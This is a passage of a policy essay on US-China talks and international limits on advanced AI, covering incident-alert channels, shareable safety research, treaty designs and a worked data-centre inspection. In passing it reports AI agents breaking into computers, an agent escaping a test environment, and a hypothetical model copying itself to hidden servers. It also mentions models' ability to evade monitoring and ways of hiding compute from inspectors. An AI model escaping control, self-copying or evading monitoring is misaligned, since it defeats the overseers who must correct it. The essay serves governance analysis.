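Messages about an AI agent would be harder to check, because a government that was attacking would also claim it was an accident. Suppose Chinese officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect Washington to send an alert in 90 percent of accidents and, as a cover story, in 60 percent of attacks. An alert would then raise the probability of an accident only from 50 to 60 percent (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.6). Now suppose an alert has to contain enough technical detail for China to find the agent and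 shut it out. An attacker would rarely give that away, say in 10 percent of cases, so an alert would raise the probability of an accident to 90 percent.

Such a channel would also make silence alarming, because with these last numbers the probability of an accident would fall to 10 percent if no alert came. But Washington might be silent because the company had not yet noticed what its agent was doing, or had not told anyone. A law that California passed in 2025 gave AI developers 15 days in most cases to report a serious safety incident to the state, which would be far too slow. The channel's usefulness therefore depends on how quickly companies in both countries must warn their own governments, which neither summit text covers.

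The technical details could be sensitive too. The best way to help a victim is often to reveal the software flaw that the agent used. But anyone who knows about the flaw can use it to attack systems that haven't been repaired, and China would be learning about it from its main rival's intelligence agencies or companies. It is probably safest to send narrower information first, such as the addresses the agent is using and how to recognise its activity.

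Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. They have struggled to reach each other by telephone in past crises. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

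China had a reason for such behaviour besides confusion. Its strategists have long suspected that crisis channels mainly make it less risky for American forces to operate close to China. They could object to an AI incident channel on similar grounds, since a good one might make American companies and officials more comfortable with moving fast. But an unannounced accident would endanger China too, however fast the Americans moved.

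### Which safety subjects can rivals share?

Bessent also wanted to exchange testing methods. Whether that is wise depends on what the two sides exchange, because some safety research would help a rival build more powerful AI. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues examined this problem in a 2025 paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They considered whether working together on a subject would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other, and concluded that verification methods and shared protocols look suitable for cooperation.

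A protocol here is an agreed procedure. For example, the two governments could agree that developers should test a model both before their own staff use it widely and before public release, record every test, and let someone outside the project decide whether the model passed. China would learn nothing from this about building better models, and the United States would benefit if Chinese companies followed the protocol, because fewer dangerous systems would reach the internet.

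Rivals have reason to develop verification devices together. A device that checks what a data centre has been computing is useful in a treaty only if both sides trust it, so both have to understand how it works. If American engineers designed one in secret, China would assume that it contained a hidden transmitter. Joint work would remove some of that suspicion, but each side would still have to keep the other's engineers away from its most valuable data centres during the work, which could otherwise become a cover for spying.

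The contents of a dangerous-capability test are risky to share. To test whether a model can help someone make a virus more contagious, experts write detailed questions and answers about the hardest steps, so anyone who obtained the test would have a partial guide to making the weapon. A developer who had the questions could also train a model to pass without making it any safer. American and Chinese officials could still agree that such tests should exist, and tell each other in general terms when a model had reached a dangerous level of capability.

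Many methods of controlling AI are hard to place on either side of this division. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models do what people want, but it also made chatbots far more useful and helped turn them into a huge business. A better way to make models follow instructions would make both a Chinese children's tutor and a Chinese military planning system more reliable. Sharing such a method looks sensible if the main fear is that someone's AI escapes everyone's control, but reckless if the main fear is that a rival's AI does exactly what its owners want.

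The United States has shared the safer part of such knowledge before. In the early 1960s it fitted some of its nuclear weapons with coded locks to prevent unauthorised use. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the principle in public, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Each superpower was safer if the other's weapons could not go off without orders. McNaughton did not publish the designs, which could have shown an enemy how to defeat the locks or how the warheads worked.

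Current American rules leave little room for closer cooperation. When the two countries renewed their general agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, thinks cooperation might begin with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even those.

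### Crisis management or a shared danger?

Statements from both governments give some support to the view that they are starting to treat AI as a matter for humanity in these talks. Xi has asked for permanent human control, and Bessent speaks of "shared risks". The American position has also changed since 2025, when Trump's administration refused to sign the Paris statement and described AI mainly as a race with China. By the end of September 2026 it had agreed to a standing dialogue with the Chinese government. The balance of power hardly shifted in those months, but AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. The break-ins seem likely to have changed some officials' beliefs about the danger, as Sears's theory would allow.

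But the arrangements the officials set up look like crisis management between rivals. Bessent's proposal covered incidents that affect national security, and he wanted to keep the two governments from misunderstanding each other. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, described the September results similarly. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that he saw the working-level talks and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make the stability of relations between the two states "more durable and institutionalized". Bessent praised the agreement on military AI, but he also told his interviewer that America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was to stay ahead.

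An accident confined to one country would show whether its government saw the talks as crisis management or as a response to a danger to everyone. Suppose an American company finds that a model has copied itself to hidden servers in Texas, and shuts the model down before it affects anything abroad. If the aim is only to manage crises between the two countries, the United States has no reason to tell China, which suspects nothing. A government that regarded loss of control as a danger to everyone would want Chinese developers to know at once, since they might be about to train a similar model. Neither government has offered to report such a case.

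In terms of the five levels of coordination, the talks have so far produced part of a shared description of the risk, a promise to exchange information and, in Lima, a voluntary commitment. Sears's theory predicts roughly this much when leaders fear the rival country more than the technology. The security dilemma predicts it too, because two governments that distrust each other still want to avoid an accidental war. The talks therefore do little to show which explanation is right.

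Crisis management can still be useful, and it sometimes leads to broader agreements. In August 1963, less than two months after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The missile crisis had frightened the leaders of both superpowers, and they used the opportunity to negotiate. But they kept building weapons, and by 1986 the world had about twice as many nuclear warheads as in 1963.

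## Proposals for binding limits, and what states would have to give up

The United States and China have agreed to tell each other about AI accidents, but neither lets anyone abroad restrict what its companies build. Most proposals for preventing a loss of control over AI would require them to accept such restrictions. So far, governments have accepted binding international rules on AI only where the rules exempt their most sensitive work.

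### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For instance, if a government uses software to sort asylum claims, applicants must be able to challenge the result. The convention is legally binding but does not limit how capable an AI system may become.

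Governments do not have to apply the convention to work that protects their national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) explains that this exemption applies whoever does the work, including private contractors. The treaty excludes national defence altogether. According to an EU summary on EU Monitor, it also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Whether the convention covers a model that might escape during a test therefore depends on how a government interprets that last condition. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who called the convention's principles "overbroad and fraught with caveats".

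Governments can also choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies that do not work for the state or to deal with the risks by other means. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway chose the obligations, Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on its own AI Act. Since private companies build most advanced AI, a government could join the convention and still require very little of the most important developers.

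By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including Britain, Japan, the EU and the United States, which signed under the Biden administration. China had not signed. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those three.

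The EU's AI Act has a similar gap, because it excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to a text on EU Monitor, the legal reason is that the EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. An army could therefore use an extremely powerful model built only for that army without following the Act. The EU's 27 governments kept military AI under national control even though they share a market, a parliament and a court, none of which the United States and China share.

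### Four designs for a limit

Proposals for stronger limits mostly follow one of four designs.

| Design | Who decides | Limit | Checks | Cost to a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International agency | A board of member governments | AI projects above a threshold need to meet safety standards | Inspections, audits and tests | Privacy for its largest projects |
| Joint project | The participating governments | Nobody develops the most advanced AI outside the project | Scientists from all members work side by side | Its own lead, and exclusive use of the results |
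| Halt | A coalition led by the United States and China | No large training runs or research towards superintelligence | Chip tracking, inspections and oversight of research | The option of building superintelligence, and some freedom of research |
| Threatened sabotage | Each government for itself | No project that a rival considers intolerable | Espionage | Protection of its own data centres from attack |

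OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to bombs. The new agency could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, test it, and restrict its use. It would not regulate models below that level, and it would let each country decide what an AI may say.

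The International Atomic Energy Agency is an awkward model for AI because its strictest inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their own facilities it may visit. An AI agency would have to inspect the most powerful countries most strictly, since they run the most dangerous projects. The chemical weapons ban is a better precedent, because its inspectors have visited American and Russian plants. But when the US Congress implemented the ban in 1998, it let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.

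The same OpenAI text suggests a joint project, which major governments would set up and many existing projects would join. Despite their rivalry, the United States, China, Russia and the EU have worked together in a similar way since 2006 on ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. But no country expects ITER to give it power over the others within a few years. A member of a joint AI project could learn as much as possible, then leave and continue alone. The project would also still be trying to build the dangerous machine, and if it succeeded, its members would have to agree on who gives the machine orders.

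Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to escape human control if anyone builds it soon, want to stop work towards it instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains their draft treaty. It would restrict the size of training runs and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, but preserve access to today's safe AI. The researchers concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

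MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose an "off switch" as an intermediate step. It consists of the laws, institutions and technical tools that would let governments halt AI development if they decided to. A government that doubts AI could escape control might still want these tools to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. But an off switch works only if governments know where the chips are and can check how people use them. Governments would therefore give up much of their secrecy before anyone had agreed to stop anything.

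Barnett and Scher think a halt might have to last for decades. They list three disadvantages: it would be hard to enforce, it would delay AI's benefits, and it is not a complete strategy, since somebody would still have to learn how to build superintelligence safely. How reasonable a halt seems depends mostly on how likely one thinks loss of control is. People who agree with MIRI that it is the default outcome can justify almost any delay, but a one-in-a-thousand chance would not justify decades.

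### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. Amadori and colleagues explain that a country with a decisive lead could shut down everyone else's AI programmes by force. To prevent such a lead, a rival might corrupt the country's training run with a cyberattack or, in an extreme case, bomb its data centre. If every government expects this response, none tries for a decisive lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

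This design has the advantage of requiring neither trust nor concern for humanity. But Barnett and Scher point out that each country would have to guard its AI well enough to keep terrorists from stealing it, yet loosely enough that rival governments could watch and sabotage the work. The design also depends on projects staying visible. Training now takes many thousands of chips in large buildings, but developers may find ways to use fewer.

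Governments would also have to judge which projects were intolerable, each relying on its own spies' reports. A training run for a better medical model could look much like a bid for dominance. Engineers whose model suddenly malfunctioned might suspect sabotage when the fault was their own. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high.

Experience with nuclear programmes suggests that sabotage delays a project without ending it. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Iran then installed many more. An AI programme might recover even faster, because a developer that keeps backup copies of its model can restart training from them.

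### An inspection in Ohio

The other three designs need some way to check what goes on inside a data centre. For example, the United States and China could create an agency and require its approval for any training run that uses more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. An American company might have a data centre in Ohio with 20,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Each chip can do about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a large training run might use 40 percent of that. At that rate, the chips could together do about 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a day, so the company would need at least 73 days to exceed the limit without approval.

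The company begins by declaring the address, the number of chips and their serial numbers. From this declaration alone, competitors learn how much computing power the company has, and the Chinese armed forces get an accurate list of targets.

Next, the agency would ask for the data centre's building plans, to check that it has no hidden rooms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends this step, which the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses. The plans also show where the power and cooling lines run, which would be useful to a saboteur.

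Then the inspectors arrive, some of them Chinese engineers. The American government has to make a private company let them in, and it may need a court warrant if the owner objects. The inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the declaration. If the company had secretly moved 5 percent of its chips elsewhere and put dummies in their place, a random check of 60 positions would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. The inspectors also look for signs that anyone has modified the chips, and they install cameras so that nobody can swap the hardware after they leave. The cameras give a foreign agency a permanent view of part of the company's premises.

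*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a further check called power accounting, which compares the power a site uses with the power its declared chips should need. Each chip in Ohio should need about 1.5 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, so the whole site should need 30 megawatts. The meter reads 36 megawatts. The extra 6 megawatts could be running 4,000 undeclared chips, or the cooling system could be inefficient.

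The inspectors also need to know what the declared chips have been computing. The company says it trained one model, well below the limit. Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds, so the inspectors could take two successive copies, repeat the training from the first and check whether it produces the second. But they would need the model, the training data and the code, which are the company's most valuable secrets. They could run the check on a sealed computer that stays in the building and reports only whether the results match, but both governments would have to trust that computer.

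A company can be protective of its information even with evaluators it has invited. METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A treaty could use a similar arrangement, but China would have to accept the inspectors' verdict without seeing the evidence. Seeing the evidence might not settle the matter either, since METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both very unsure how to interpret some of it.

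In Ohio, the inspectors trace the additional power to a locked hall and ask to go in. The company replies that the hall belongs to a military customer, and the president refuses entry on grounds of national security. The refusal doesn't show whether the United States is cheating, because an honest government protecting military secrets would also refuse. The agency's board can vote that the United States has broken the treaty, but it cannot force the government to let inspectors in. If the board appeals to the Security Council, the United States can veto any penalty. China then has to decide whether to stay in a treaty that its rival may be violating.

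In 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two sites in North Korea that it suspected of storing undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The negotiators of an AI treaty could prepare for the dispute in Ohio. They might let inspectors count the chips in a military hall with the racks covered and without asking what the chips compute. This would protect most military secrets and still reveal a large hidden cluster. It would not show whether the army was training a forbidden model on its declared chips.

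### What would remain hidden

Checks at declared sites do not reveal undeclared chips. A secret cluster of 5,000 H200s could reach the limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than ten months. It would need about 7.5 megawatts, which could be hidden within a large factory's electricity use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests looking for such clusters in suppliers' records, news reports and social media posts, and inspecting suspicious sites. It warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites. If they could one day train on networks of thousands of consumer devices, checks that focus on AI chips would no longer work.

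A limit on training also misses some of the ways developers improve a model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that developers refine models after the main training, for example by teaching them to reason through difficult problems. This refinement can improve a model much more than the main training does for the same amount of computing. A company could therefore train a model just below the limit and make it far more capable afterwards.

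Better methods would also weaken any fixed limit. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, it would fall to about a thousandth in ten years. The work of the data centre in Ohio would then take about 20 chips. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it applied to ordinary offices and universities, or stop people from discovering better methods. MIRI's draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips. Inspectors cannot count ideas, so they would have to rely largely on interviews and whistleblowers.

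### Is verification the missing piece?

These difficulties suggest another explanation for the lack of binding limits, which is that governments would accept them if they could reliably check compliance. The 1963 nuclear test ban partly supports this view, because it left out underground tests, which were hard to detect from a distance. The negotiators had discussed a complete ban, but the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. On that precedent, a first AI treaty would cover only what outsiders can see, such as the largest data centres.

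The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles supports the opposite view. Its inspectors mostly counted and measured missiles and watched factory gates, which they could have done decades earlier. But Mikhail Gorbachev, unlike earlier Soviet leaders, was willing to let them in.

AI seems closer to the second case so far. Governments could already agree to declare their largest data centres and check the declarations with satellite photographs, electricity meters and serial numbers. The United States and China have not offered even that. When American officials rejected international control in 2025 and 2026, they objected to the control itself and did not ask for better inspections. The lack of good ways to check compliance is a strong reason to doubt that a complete halt could work, but it does not explain why governments have refused modest limits they could check today.

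### Britain's Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed new international rules on 30 November 2026, shortly after a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry that he thought was AI-assisted. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for the Manchester Compact, which Britain wants the G20 to adopt in 2027. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI should serve the public in fields such as science and medicine and stay out of criminals' hands.

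Burnham argues that action is urgent because AI may soon improve itself with little or no human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute supported him in a public letter warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute saw no reliable proof that these methods would work on more powerful systems.

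The guardrail on independent checks is the most demanding, because it would require American and Chinese companies to let outsiders judge their precautions. The institute has promised details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. As described so far, the Compact has no threshold at which a company would have to stop, and the G20 cannot bind anyone. The Compact would probably be a shared description of the risk and some voluntary commitments, roughly what the Bletchley and Seoul summits produced.

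Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain also plans to wait for this agreement before passing its own dedicated AI law. One argument for waiting is that a strict British law might drive researchers abroad without making the world much safer. But Britain would be more persuasive in asking China and the United States to accept independent checks if it had already imposed them on Google DeepMind, a leading developer headquartered in London and the company Britain can reach most easily.

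### The companies' limits and the argument about the yardstick

OpenAI proposed its own limits the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman look at AI from commercial, national and human perspectives. They think it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

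They argue that without common rules, careful companies fall behind. When one of its agents escaped from a test environment in September, OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models. Constantin reports that the company said this came at "a real competitive cost". A company that has accepted such a disadvantage has an obvious interest in imposing it on its competitors too. That does not make the proposal wrong, since a rule that applies to every company is the standard remedy for this problem.

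A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick for limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). If a model gives each word that comes next a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. A better model might give the right words a probability of one third, for a perplexity of 3. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Companies could agree not to train a model below a certain loss until they were able to understand and monitor models at that level.

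Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and praised Pachocki for sharing data that companies normally keep to themselves, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit.

The main problem is that loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, that have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. In his other example, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped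 GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on the first stage would also push companies to do more in the second, where he sees a greater danger of models learning unintended behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

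He would add three measures to loss: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder for outsiders to check. METR studied the last one at Anthropic, which redacted most of the best evidence. Loss is a single number that an inspector could recompute on a sealed machine. Nobody can measure the research speed-up that way, because it depends on how hundreds of people and thousands of AI agents spend their time.

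Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a way to get closer to that kind of information. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, so they would see far more than an inspector on a short visit. But this would be one country's law, and it is hard to imagine Congress giving a Chinese evaluator an employee's access to Anthropic.

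### The case against limits

Opponents worry about how much power the limits would give whoever enforces them. Any government that wanted to dominate the others would want control of an agency that knew the location of every large computer and could order any of them shut down. OpenAI proposed the agency in 2023 and warned in the same text that stopping superintelligence altogether would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, see a moderate risk that it could leave the world with a harmful and lasting political order, but they think a national race to dominance would be worse in this respect.

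A limit could also make cheating more rewarding. A secret project with 5,000 chips would be hopelessly behind in an open race, but it could lead the world if everyone else had stopped. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States had given up its own, and an AI programme would be easier to hide in some ways because it needs no dangerous materials. Supporters of a halt can answer that a secret project would need every one of its many talented staff to keep quiet for years.

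The benefits lost to delay are harder to dismiss, since nobody knows what advanced AI would achieve. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean roughly 6 million more deaths. The world has more than 8 billion people, so a year's delay would still save lives on balance if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Anyone who takes the danger seriously would consider that a small reduction. But delay is worthwhile only if it makes AI safer, which it would not do if it merely let a less careful country catch up.

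### Is self-interest enough?

A government that cares only about its own citizens could still want limits on AI. Suppose it values agreed limits at 50, winning a race at 100, losing to a country whose AI is safe at 20, and a catastrophe at 0. If it has an even chance of winning, a race with no risk of catastrophe is worth 60 to it. It does better with limits once it believes a race has more than a one in six chance of ending in catastrophe.

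The result depends heavily on how confident a government is of winning. One that expects to win nine times out of ten values racing at 92, so it prefers limits only if it thinks a catastrophe is at least 46 percent likely. The country that is ahead must therefore think a catastrophe much more likely than its rival does before an agreement makes sense to it. This may partly explain why American leaders have shown less interest in limits than Chinese leaders, although China has not offered to accept inspections either.

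The argument also depends on leaders weighing benefits and dangers for the whole country over many years. A president gets credit for a booming stock market now, while a catastrophe may come after he leaves office. Self-interest could be enough for a treaty if leaders believed the danger was both large and close. At present it seems more likely to produce measures that require few concessions, such as the channel for reporting incidents.

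### What middle powers could do alone

Countries that do not lead in AI could bring the Council of Europe's convention into force without the United States. Ratifications by Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Japan, added to the EU's, would be enough. The convention would strengthen protections for citizens but would not slow the development of advanced AI.

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have influence over the supply of advanced chips, which depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, factories in Taiwan and memory that comes mostly from South Korea. If the three countries withheld these products together, they could slow both the United States and China. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on American protection, and the Netherlands is in NATO, so none of them is likely to use this power against Washington, whatever it thinks of the risk from AI.

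The EU could instead make independent testing a condition of selling an advanced model in its market. A developer might respond by keeping its best models out of Europe, and the rule would not cover systems it used only inside its own laboratories, where loss of control might begin.

Middle powers acting alone can probably help most by developing ways to check compliance with a treaty before anyone signs one. Britain has offered its AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, and Washington and Beijing might find it easier to trust a device for checking data centres if neither had built it. Sweden did something similar for nuclear testing. In 1976 it persuaded the disarmament conference in Geneva to set up a group of scientists, who spent two decades working out how to detect underground explosions with a worldwide network of seismic stations. The treaty banning all nuclear tests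 followed in 1996. It has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, but its network detected every North Korean nuclear test between 2006 and 2017.
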